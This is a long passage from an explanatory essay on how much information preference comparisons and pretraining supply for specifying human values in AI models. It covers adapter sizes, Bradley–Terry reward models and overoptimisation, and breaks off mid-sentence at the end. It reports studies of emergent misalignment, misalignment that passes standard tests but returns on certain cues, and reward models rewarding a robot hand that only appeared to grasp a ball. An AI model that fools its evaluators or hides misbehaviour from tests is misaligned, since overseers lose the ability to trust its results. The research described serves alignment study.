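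Other programs store an adapter, a small set of new parameters that modifies the model's existing ones. The usual method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices to one of the model's large matrices. A large matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains 16.8 million parameters. The smallest possible adapter for it, of rank 1, has one column and one row of 4,096 numbers each. At 16 bits per number, this adapter takes 131,072 bits, or 16 KB.

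The remaining programs store a prompt and put it in front of every question. The prompt contains a few worked examples and sometimes an explanation of the task. The model compresses the prompt in the same way as training examples.

### What a few thousand bits can do

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested three pretrained models: SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and two versions of Olmo3, with 7 billion and 32 billion. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, the models initially solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2 per cent. In English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a 100-point scale that measures overlap with a reference translation.

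The script probably accounts for most of those bits. Most of the shortest programs were prompts, and the script for a prompt takes 3,704 bits. That would leave 654 bits for the mathematics prompt and 288 for the translation prompt. A prompt of several hundred tokens can fit into 654 bits if the model assigns high probability to most of the tokens.

Further gains required much longer programs. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4 per cent on the mathematics problems with a program of 151 KB, about 277 times as long, and the largest programs did not do much better. On an instruction-following test, all three models needed slightly more than 10 million bits (1.25 MB) to reach their best scores. SmolLM3's mathematics scores kept rising until the program reached about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of the model's entire file, so the adaptation behind its highest scores was not superficial.

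The researchers also compared models at different stages of training, and found that pretraining made good performance possible while post-training greatly shortened the program needed to reach it. With random parameters, the best score they could get from Olmo3-7B on mathematics was 1.1 per cent. After pretraining it was 67.6 per cent, but this required a program of about 5 million bits. After post-training, the best scores were higher, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought little further improvement on either mathematics or instructions.

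However, post-training also supplied a lot of information. SmolLM3's developers used 37.5 billion different tokens for it, or about 150 GB of data. The post-training data for both models also included training material for the same mathematics and instruction tests. A short program can be enough for a post-trained model partly because post-training has already supplied the other information it needs.

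All of these lengths are upper bounds, since shorter programs may exist. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also couldn't calculate how much information a model contains about a task, because they had no good estimate of the task's complexity without the model. None of their tasks measures values. The instruction test, for example, checks whether an answer obeys rules such as using only lower-case letters or avoiding commas. Applying these results to values assumes that the model can already produce good conduct, just as it can already produce good arithmetic.

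### Thirteen parameters

Reinforcement learning can produce even smaller adaptations. A model attempts a problem several times, and training makes the attempts that score well more likely. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, 2026) used this method to train an adapter with 13 parameters (208 bits) for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model. The model's score on the maths benchmark GSM8K rose from 76 to 91 per cent. The paper also gives a baseline of 88.2 per cent for the untrained model, which would reduce the gain to about 3 points. With an adapter of the same size trained to imitate written solutions, the model scored 83 per cent.

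A mathematics course would not fit into 208 bits. The researchers theorize that the model already had the necessary knowledge and learned only a different style, such as writing longer answers. Qwen models may also have seen similar problems in pretraining. Llama models, from another developer, typically needed about ten times as many trained parameters to perform as well.

Larger models in the Qwen family needed fewer trained parameters to come within 5 per cent of their best performance. A larger model has more room for human values, and if this result holds for values, it may also need less information to bring out what it has learned about them. The size argument leaves out this second effect.

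Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found a similar pattern with the truth of simple statements, some of them containing "not". A simple classifier could use the internal activity of every model tested to tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly. Yet several pretrained models answered poorly when asked whether the statements were true. Post-training fixed those answers by getting the models to use information they already represented.

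### One direction for good and bad conduct

The argument that it takes little information to pick out human values in a pretrained model rests largely on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training changes a model's behavior broadly. For instance, after OpenAI's GPT-4o was trained on a few thousand examples of code with security flaws, it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This suggests that the model may already have had something like a general setting for good and bad.

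In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for this setting inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that broke down the model's internal activity into 2.1 million directions, only a few of which were active at once. They trained copies of GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance, and found the 1,000 directions whose activity rose most. Then they added each of these directions to the original model's activity to see how its answers changed.

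In ordinary text, the direction with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies suppressed those answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to imitate such characters in pretraining, and that training on bad advice strengthened the imitation because these characters are more likely to give bad advice.

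Naming one of 2.1 million directions takes log₂ 2,100,000, or about 21 bits. Without the autoencoder's list, someone would have to write out the direction itself. In a model that represents each token with 4,096 numbers, that takes 65,536 bits, or 8 KB, at 16 bits per number. Both figures are much smaller than the estimates of V, which start at tens of megabytes, excluding guesses that cover only innate drives.

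Other results also suggest that a small amount of information is enough. Wang and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, which gives the model only a score for each answer, and concluded that misalignment is "easy to specify". According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), even a single rank-1 adapter can cause it, though researchers still disagree about why it spreads so widely. Chat models also seem to have a direction for the helpful character they adopt by default. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a model's position along it as "somewhat fragile", since some ordinary conversations can move the model away from the helpful end.

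Some people in the alignment debates hope for the reverse effect, that training a model to behave well in a few areas will make it behave well in many. Wang and colleagues found something like this when they trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code. Malicious answers almost disappeared, even on topics unrelated to code. But Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) ran repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment in *An Emergent Mirage*, and most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared when they controlled for response length.

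The evidence for one general direction is also mixed. In the GPT-4o experiments, different directions produced different kinds of misconduct. The toxic persona direction increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while a direction for sarcasm and satire caused factual errors.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared the misalignment directions that different training sets produce in the same model, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In Olmo3.1-32B, the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical-advice direction from the model trained on bad medical advice reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48 to 1.30 per cent.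 Removing the insecure-code direction from the same model instead raised the rate to 15.28 per cent.

They also found that misbehaviour was worst on questions that the original model represented similarly to the training examples. A single switch for good and evil would not produce this pattern.

### What a direction leaves out

Even if one direction controlled most of a model's good and bad conduct, it would only point to what the model had already learned, as a direction for elephants does.

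One participant in the alignment debates had taken such directions as evidence that human values are simple, but accepted much of this objection. The participant now described the direction as a scale on which the model places things, and located the model's concept of goodness in the parameters that the direction activates. The participant proposed estimating the fraction of parameters involved as a better measure of the concept's length, and guessed that fewer than ten directions would account for most of the variation in people's moral judgements.

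Even if that guess is right, the number of directions is different from the length of the description. A chess program rates a position with one number, but calculating that number well takes a long program because it depends on how all the pieces interact. Moral judgement could similarly produce a single verdict, from terrible to excellent, and still depend on thousands of facts about people and their circumstances.

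An inequality that Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove makes the same point in bits. Apart from a small constant,

C(T at d) ≤ C(T at d | model) + shortest description of the model.

For Olmo3-32B at 72.2 per cent on the mathematics problems, the first term on the right is at most 545 bytes. The model's file is 64 GB at 16 bits per parameter. The resulting upper bound on the full complexity of the task is therefore about 64 GB, and the short program is not evidence that school mathematics is simple.

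A direction that depends on the rest of its model should not work well in another model, and the experiments in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) support this. Steering with a model's own direction cut misaligned answers from 70 to 32 out of 115 in a Qwen model, and from 83 to 32 in a Llama model. Random and unrelated directions, used as controls, had less than half the effect in both models. Directions taken from other models sometimes reduced misaligned answers just as much, but in every case at least one control had half the effect or more. The benefit may therefore have come from disturbing the model's activity rather than from anything specific to the borrowed direction.

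### Cheap near-misses

A short program is useful only if it brings out the intended values. There are 2⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁵⁰⁵, programs with exactly 5,000 bits, and most of them do nothing sensible. Many others might make a model follow something that resembles human values. A yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit of information, so singling out one program takes at least 5,000 answers if all are equally likely at the start. Fewer answers are enough if several programs would do equally well. For example, if one program in every 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is acceptable, finding one takes about 1,000 bits of evidence.

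A model learns from pretraining text what people would endorse on reflection, as far as people write about it. It also learns what people approve of, what they say in public, what sounds kind and what the law allows. All of these then take little extra information to specify, and they agree with the intended values most of the time.

Minimum description length, which favours the rule that gives the shortest total message, gives a rough idea of the effect on training. At 8 bits per character, the stand-in, "what people approve of", takes 176 bits and the intended rule, "what people would endorse on reflection", takes 312, a difference of 136 bits. If the stand-in needs an extra 0.01 bits to encode each training judgement, the intended rule gives the shorter total message after 13,600 judgements. In a network without these concepts, the difference in length might be a million bits, and the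 intended rule would then need 100 million judgements.

These figures are only an illustration, because a real model does not store its goals as English phrases and gradient descent does not compare the lengths of messages. But they show how pretraining could help even when a near-miss has a shorter description than the intended values. A smaller difference in length takes less evidence to overcome, if the training data contains cases where the two rules disagree.

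Experiments have found directions that improve a model's behaviour without representing good values. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in December 2025, strengthening one direction brought the rate of malicious answers below 1 per cent in every misaligned model tested. This direction was most active on instructions and explanations in web pages, and on the marker that begins the assistant's reply in conversations. Strengthening it made answers clear, neutral and practical, while weakening it made them creative and whimsical. Someone who saw only the drop in malicious answers could easily mistake this direction for one that represents good values.

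If Anyone Builds It's *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a companion page to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, raises the same concern about "goodness" directions in general. Such a direction might give too much weight to social consensus and too little to uncomfortable truths. The two would rarely conflict in everyday questions, but a very powerful system that pursued the direction as far as possible could produce outcomes people would not want. The page also expresses doubt that having the concept would make an AI care about it, which is a separate dispute.

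Even training data without mistakes can produce a near-miss. In another of Laubrock's experiments, models judged whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the training data improved the models' answers about newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but made them tend to call human chat messages AI-written and AI chat messages human. The answers followed a pattern in the models' internal activity that distinguished human from AI news texts but was reversed in chats. The 2,000 labels carried at most 2,000 bits, which was enough to select a pattern but not the right one for every kind of text.

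Tests that resemble the training data too closely can miss such errors. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined fixes for emergent misalignment, such as mixing harmless examples into the training data or training on harmless examples afterwards. Some of the repaired models passed standard tests and answered simple questions well but still misbehaved when the conversation contained certain cues. A developer who chose among short programs by their scores on the standard tests would have had no reason to reject these models.

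## What preference comparisons can and cannot teach

A few thousand bits may be enough to bring out what a pretrained model has learned about human values, but developers still need evidence about which bits to add. They get most of that evidence from the preference comparisons they use to train the reward model.

### Turning choices into scores

The usual training formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which also serves to rank sports teams. Each output has a score r, and the probability that a person prefers output A to output B depends only on the difference between their scores:

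P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

The probability is 50 per cent if the scores are equal, 73 per cent if A leads by 1 point, and 95 per cent if A leads by 3.

The loss for each comparison is −log₂ of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's actual choice, just as pretraining uses the probability of the actual next word. Suppose two answers to a question about wine stains have scores of 2 and 1, which gives the first a 73 per cent probability of being chosen. If the person chose the first answer, the loss is −log₂ 0.73, or 0.45 bits. A training step might move the scores to 2.2 and 0.8, which raises the probability to 80 per cent and lowers the loss to 0.32 bits. If the person had chosen the second answer, the loss would have been 1.89 bits, and training would have pushed the scores harder in the opposite direction.

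Since only differences matter, adding the same number to the scores of all answers to a request doesn't affect how they compare. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this number can be different for every request. So a score of 5 for a poem and 2 for tax advice doesn't mean the poem is better. OpenAI's researchers had to choose a zero point when they built InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human comparisons. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), they shifted the scores so that the answers their workers wrote averaged zero.

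Reward models have far less data per item than sports leagues do. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts them with a public ranking of 130 chatbots, in which chatbots averaged more than 26,000 comparisons each. An output in a reward model's training data usually appears in only one comparison. That gives N/2 comparisons for N outputs, while scoring every output separately takes at least on the order of N log N. A reward model must also score outputs that nobody has compared, which it can do only by using features that outputs share. It gets those features mostly from the pretrained model it started as.

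### How many bits the comparisons carry

A comparison carries at most 1 bit of information, and less if the result is easy to predict. For example, a choice between a helpful answer and gibberish carries almost none, because nearly everyone would choose the helpful answer.

Mistakes reduce the information further. If people's choices match the intended preference 75 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, each comparison carries at most

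1 − H(0.25) = 0.19 bits.

A dataset of 300,000 comparisons then contains at most 37.5 kilobytes (kB) of information about the intended values if every choice is right, or about 7 kB with this error rate. At 2 bits per parameter, a reward model with 4 billion parameters can store 1 gigabyte (GB), about 27,000 times as much as the error-free dataset contains.

Counting comparisons can also overstate the information in them. InstructGPT's workers ranked between four and nine outputs at a time, and the researchers turned each ranking into pairs. Ranking nine outputs produces 36 pairs, but there are only 362,880 possible rankings, so the 36 comparisons together carry at most 18.5 bits. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they kept the pairs from each ranking together.

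The true error rate is hard to measure. InstructGPT's workers agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. If each worker is right with probability q and errors are independent, two workers agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Solving for q gives about 84 per cent, which corresponds to about 0.36 bits of information per comparison. But workers also agree when they make the same mistake, so high agreement does not prove accuracy.

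*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a general form of this limit. A reward function learned only from a k-bit message about the true one, such as a compressed set of comparisons, can contain at most k bits of information about the true one. If a value function takes 775 MB to describe, the length of the genome, a developer starting from nothing would need at least 6.2 billion perfect comparisons to identify it, or about 33 billion at 75 per cent accuracy. Ten thousand people each making one comparison a minute for eight hours a day would take three and a half years to make 6.2 billion comparisons and almost 19 years to make 33 billion.

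With a pretrained model, the comparisons only have to supply the information the model lacks. If it lacks 5,000 bits, the minimum falls to 5,000 perfect comparisons, or about 26,500 at 75 per cent accuracy.

How much is missing depends on what the system will do with its reward function. Marklund and colleagues argue that a very capable system needs a prohibitively large amount of information if its reward depends only on outcomes. In their example, a humanoid robot with an untrained, random control network falls over and lies there. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function is far more dangerous because it can rearrange the world to get a high score. Their argument assumes that nearly all outcomes are worth far less to people than the present state of the world. They also show that, under their conditions, limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids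 catastrophe and still produces valuable results. A few thousand bits could therefore be enough for a modest assistant but not for a system that searches very widely for the highest score.

### How much better the outputs can get

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how far a given number of comparisons can improve a system's outputs. They distinguish the proxy reward, which is the score from the trained reward model, from the gold reward, the true score that it tries to predict. Their upper limit on the average gain in gold reward is

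gain ≤ σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward, which measures how widely outputs vary in quality. M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all possible outputs that are suitable answers to a given prompt. K limits how far training may shift the system's probability distribution over outputs from the original. It is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The logarithm is natural, and "min" means the smaller of the two quantities.

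The formula comes from the fact that the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies on average at most σ√(2 log n) above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M different outputs, about 2pM of which are suitable for the prompt. Even someone who knew the exact gold reward of all those outputs could do no better than choose the best one. K limits the search in a similar way. Choosing the best of N samples gives K = log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 8 for N = 8,192.

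More data brings small improvements because M is inside a logarithm and a square root. If p is 1 and K is large enough not to matter, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit from 4.17σ to 5.16σ, or by about a quarter. If only 1 per cent of outputs suit a typical prompt, the same increase in data raises the limit by 45 per cent, but from a lower starting value.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted shape using a 70-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, compared them in 300 pairs per prompt, and trained proxy models with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. Each proxy then chose the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and the researchers recorded the highest average gold reward it reached for any number of answers.

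When every label agreed with the gold model, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in these peaks. When random errors reversed about a third of the labels, it explained 95 to 96 per cent. For the smallest proxy with perfect labels, a curve based on √M explained only 80 per cent and a straight line in M 57 per cent. A curve based on log M fit almost as well as the predicted √(log M) curve, and for that proxy the researchers could not distinguish the two statistically.

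The experiments support the slow growth but not the exact numbers in the limit. The fitted curves have a free starting height, a, which the formula lacks. K also never exceeded about 8, so with p equal to 1 the limit would stop rising at around 1,500 comparisons. The measured gains kept rising far beyond that point, which is consistent with the limit because gains can rise while staying below it. The experiments did not use human preferences, which Aouad and colleagues leave for future work.

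The formula does not include the number of parameters. This matters for the size argument because, within this theory, no amount of extra capacity can make up for missing comparisons. But the theory also assumes that knowing one output's gold reward does not help predict another's. Taken literally, it predicts no gain on outputs outside the dataset, and the test used only such outputs. The proxies did well on them because they had learned features that good answers share, so a better pretrained model might get more from the same comparisons.

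### An estimate of 20 billion demonstrations

The LessWrong post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* gives a much more discouraging estimate, that values with 1,000 independent dimensions could take at least 20 billion examples to learn. It argues that learning human values is feasible only if evolution shaped human motivation through a few narrow channels. The author is confident in the direction of the argument but not in the numbers.

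The calculation uses a theorem from Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a person's reward function by watching the person act. The theorem concerns a learner that watches an expert perform a task, such as driving, and then tries to do as well. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's total reward comes within ε of the expert's if the number of demonstrations is at least

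2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ).

In this formula, k is the number of features that affect the reward, such as collisions or the choice of lane. The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. A γ of 0.9 corresponds to a horizon of about 10 steps, and 0.99 to about 100. The post uses an error ε of 0.1 and a failure probability δ of 0.05. The table gives the results, and its final row uses a different interpretation of the error.

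| Permitted error | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.1, with γ = 0.9 | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| 0.1, with γ = 0.99 | 120 million | 21 billion |
| 10 per cent of the maximum reward, with either γ | 12,000 | 2.1 million |

In the theorem, ε is an absolute amount of total reward, so an error of 0.1 is not the 10 per cent tolerance the post describes. Each step can earn up to 1 point, so at a discount factor of 0.99 the total can reach 100, and 0.1 is a thousandth of that. Allowing an error of 10 per cent of the maximum reduces the number of demonstrations from 21 billion to 2.1 million.

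Abbeel and Ng proved that the corrected number of demonstrations is sufficient. The post treats it as necessary, but a better method might need far fewer. The theorem also makes the task look easier than it is by assuming that the learner already has the right list of features and that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The formula counts whole demonstrations, which can carry much more than one bit each, so its results don't convert directly into numbers of comparisons.

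Under the test the post proposes, predictions of people's choices should stop improving much after roughly 150 comparisons if values have about ten dimensions. In the experiments by Aouad and colleagues, the proxies' results were still improving between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. But the gold standard was a language model that judged code and mathematics as well as everyday questions, so this improvement is weak evidence about the number of dimensions in human values.

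Abbeel and Ng's learner may perform as well as the expert without recovering the expert's reward function. Several reward functions can lead to the same behaviour, and the difference between them matters only when the learner enters a situation where they lead to different actions.

### Different rewards that fit the same data

Suppose every comparison in a dataset pairs a correct answer of 200 words with an incorrect answer of 100 words, and people choose the correct one 95 per cent of the time. A simple reward model gives *a* points for being correct and *b* points for each 100 words, so the correct answer always leads by *a* + *b* points. The Bradley–Terry formula fits the data best when this lead is about 3, and any *a* and *b* that add up to that total fit equally well.

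One solution gives 3 points for correctness and none for length, and another does the reverse. They make identical predictions about every comparison in the dataset, but they disagree when a correct answer of 100 words is compared with an incorrect one of 200. The first solution gives the correct answer a 95 per cent chance of winning, and the second gives it 5 per cent. If training splits the points evenly, the chance is 50 per cent.

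Another million comparisons of the same kind would not help, because they contain no information about how to divide the 3 points. Adding parameters wouldn't help either, because a larger network can represent both solutions, just as the small one can, and both have the same loss. The problem is a lack of identifiability, meaning that no amount of this kind of data can single out one function among those that fit. A few comparisons between short correct answers and long incorrect ones would help more than the million.

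Real systems have made similar mistakes. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes how some agents trained on the video game CoinRun learned to run to the right instead of getting the coin, because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) examines such errors in reward models trained on comparisons. The errors got worse when irrelevant features varied along with the relevant ones, when choices were noisy, and when information about the situation was missing. An agent trained on a mistaken reward model moved into situations unlike those in the training data, where its predicted reward was high but its true reward was low.

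*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly which differences between reward functions remain hidden even with unlimited data. Some are harmless. For instance, an agent might get 5 extra points for entering a room and lose them on leaving. If every course of action starts and ends outside the room, the extra points cancel out (ignoring discounting), so the totals and the ranking of the options stay the same.

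A more serious gap arises if people never make mistakes, because their choices then show only the order of their preferences. Suppose someone prefers a full repair of a car to a partial repair, and a partial repair to none. This order doesn't settle whether the person would give up a certain partial repair for an even chance of a full repair or none. Random mistakes can show how strong a preference is, but only if each comparison is repeated many times and the mistakes follow the assumed Bradley–Terry formula. Under that formula, a person who chooses the full repair 99 per cent of the time cares more about the difference than one who chooses it 73 per cent of the time.

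Comparisons also do not determine the reward for anything that cannot happen where people collect the data. For example, a reward model may have learned from answers by a language model too weak to write convincing false proofs. If a stronger model later produces such proofs, the reward model's scores for them depend on how it happens to generalise.

Watching people act leaves even more uncertainty about their reward function. Suppose a delivery route ends in the right street half the time and in a ditch the other half. The true reward is +1 for the street and −1 for the ditch, so the average is 0. A reward function with the signs reversed has the same average and leads to the same decisions about the route. If a flood makes the ditch nine times as likely as the street, the true average falls to −0.8, while the reversed function gives +0.8. Skalse and colleagues proved that for data of this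 kind, the learned reward of an action can take any value wherever the action's outcome probabilities differ between the old environment and the new one.

### Preferences and mistakes

A person's choices depend on what they want and how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the second part a planner, meaning whatever turns a reward function into behaviour. They show that any reward function can produce any behaviour, given the right planner.

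Suppose a pastry chef wants to give up sugar but eats a slice of cake every evening. Everything she does fits three explanations: she wants cake and gets it, she wants to avoid cake but is perfectly irrational and always does the opposite of what she wants, or she wants nothing in particular and follows a fixed routine. Watching her for another year would not rule any of them out.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation makes the problem worse. Any complete explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the three odd explanations add almost nothing to that minimum. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds only a few bits, so the correct explanation is hardly simpler than its opposite. A realistic account of the chef would also have to specify how weak her will is, when it fails and which of her later regrets to take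 seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons to expect this to take many extra bits, but do not prove it.

They conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that behaviour alone cannot establish. The Bradley–Terry formula contains one, because it treats each choice as an attempt to pick the better output, with random slips that become rarer as the difference in quality grows. This assumption rules out the perfectly irrational chef, but if people's slips are not random, the reward model learns them as preferences.

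Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their result would fail in a language that had a short word for the realistic account. A pretrained model may be closer to such a language than an untrained network, because it has learned from text in which people often discuss temptation, regret and what someone really wanted.

### When judges share a mistake

Random errors cancel out. If 11 people judge the same pair and each is right 75 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right about 97 per cent of the time. With 101 people, the majority is wrong less than once in ten million cases. Noise therefore increases the number of judgments needed but doesn't change what the reward model eventually learns.

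Errors that people share don't cancel out when their judgments are combined. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball, but it looked as if it was holding the ball, and people approved. A hundred more viewers of the same video would probably have made the same mistake.

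Such cases violate an assumption in Sun and colleagues' derivation of the Bradley–Terry formula. The derivation assumes that every output has a true value, to which each judge adds a personal bias. The differences between these biases must be random and independent, with a particular bell-shaped distribution. If most judges overrate confident answers, the average bias differs between outputs. The reward model then learns the true value plus the shared bias, and more data only makes its estimate of that sum more precise.

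When judges share an error, "what the judges approve of" fits the data better than the intended values do, whereas in the case of the long correct answers, the intended reward and its rival fit equally well. Suppose that judges prefer the more accurate answer except in 2 per cent of comparisons, where invented citations in the worse answer fool them. A dataset of 300,000 comparisons would contain 6,000 such cases. A reward model that gives the accurate answer a 95 per cent chance of being preferred in those cases loses 4.3 bits on each one. If it learns to favour the invented citations with the same confidence, it loses less than 0.1 bits on each, which saves about 25,000 bits in total.

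A small model may be unable to recognise the citations, so it would treat these cases like the rest and still favour accuracy, which happens to be what the developers want. A larger model can learn the exception, which lets it predict the judges' choices better but represent the intended values worse. This is a deduction from the loss function, not an experimental result, and a larger model might also have a clearer concept of accuracy that makes up for the difference. But extra capacity alone does not prevent a model from learning the judges' errors.

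Ordinary tests do not reveal errors shared by the people making the comparisons, because a model that learns those errors predicts new choices better. Memorising random errors makes the predictions worse, so developers notice. OpenAI's researchers divided InstructGPT's workers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of the choices made by workers in the training groups and 69.6 per cent of those made by workers in the remaining group. The small drop suggests that the models learned more than individual quirks, but any mistakes common to all five groups would have raised both numbers.

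OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes using the same pool of people to train and evaluate a model as "perilous". Good results show that the model has learned to satisfy those people, but not that their judgements capture what matters. The researchers published samples of the model's writing so that readers could judge for themselves.

### Ways to supply what comparisons lack

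Developers can collect more varied data. Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two sources reduces ambiguity whenever each resolves something the other doesn't. They also found that most common sources leave similar ambiguities within one environment, so collecting data in several environments may help more. In the example of the long correct answers, adding a handful of short correct ones would be enough to separate length from correctness. But it is hard to know which features to separate. With 1,000 features, there are 499,500 pairs that might vary together, and Tien and colleagues found that overlooking a single factor can lead to unexpected behaviour.

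Developers can also state principles in words. "Do not prefer an answer because it is longer" is 44 characters, or 352 bits at 8 bits each, and it settles a question that a million badly chosen comparisons would leave open. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model judges outputs against written principles. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* cites a finding that this method produced more helpful and less harmful answers than standard training on human comparisons. However, a principle works only as well as the model interprets it, and it can correct only biases its writers have noticed.

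Lang and Forré propose modeling what the judges believe. They assume that a person values an event by adding up its features, each weighted by how much the person cares about it. The person's feedback uses the same weights but applies them to the features the person believes are present. In the robot example, the judge approves because she believes the hand is grasping the ball. Standard training assigns her approval to what actually happened, so it rewards placing the hand in front of the ball. Training that accounted for her belief would assign the approval to grasping.

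Some ambiguity about a judge's values can remain even if the learner knows her beliefs perfectly. If she believes that every confident answer is correct and every hesitant one is wrong, the learner can infer only the combined weight she gives to confidence and correctness. Lang and Forré proved that the ambiguity disappears if her beliefs about different observations vary enough to cover every combination of features that the environment allows.

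Nobody can write down all of a person's beliefs and features, so they also looked for a weaker requirement. They showed that an inexact model of the judge can be good enough if it can represent every set of values and every pattern of feedback that the true model could. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large pretrained model, which may already contain many of the features that people use. They have not tested this proposal in practice.

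Pretraining may also help more directly. People routinely work out what others want from very little behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about human motives and mistakes. A model that has learned these assumptions from text could use them to interpret comparisons, and might need few of them. But the comparisons can't confirm that the model uses the right assumptions. For example, a pretrained model can represent both an answer's correctness and its length, and length is much easier to compute. To find out which one the reward model has learned, a developer has to test it on a short correct answer and a long wrong one.

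## Reward models of different sizes in experiments

A larger reward model cannot supply information that its preference comparisons lack, but it might make better use of the comparisons it has. Researchers test this by training reward models of different sizes on the same data, then optimising another model's outputs against each one.

### A gold model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a gold reward model, as Aouad and colleagues did later, to avoid the cost of collecting human judgements. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it on human comparisons for InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the answer it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

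They then used each proxy to improve the answers of a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which keeps the answer with the highest proxy score out of n. With both methods, the gold reward rose at first and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising, a pattern known as overoptimisation.

Gao and colleagues described the gold reward with two formulas. Both use d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's outputs and the optimised ones:

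best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d).

Here α controls the early rise and β the later decline. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the gold reward is α²/4β. Halving β with α fixed therefore doubles both the distance to the peak and its height. Because the divergence grows only as the logarithm of n, a peak at 20 answers would move to about 10,000. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

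As the proxy reward models grew, β fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same at every size, so the improvement came almost entirely from the lower β. Larger reward models delayed overoptimisation and raised the peak, but the fitted curves still turned downwards eventually.

One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Among 1,000, it scored a description of a tornado highest, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. Among 30,000, the top answer was about a pothole, with a proxy reward of 0.95 and a gold reward of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model is therefore also imperfect at scoring riddles, and the experiment measures only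 how well the proxies match it.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and larger proxies did not need substantially fewer comparisons to start improving. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not. Gao and colleagues note that some other results at OpenAI contradict their finding about the threshold. They also found no clean formula for the effect of data, and Aouad and colleagues later tried to supply one.

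### Why the gold reward falls

Random error in the reward model cannot explain the decline. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves. For an answer whose proxy reward is a certain amount above average, the expected gain in gold reward is

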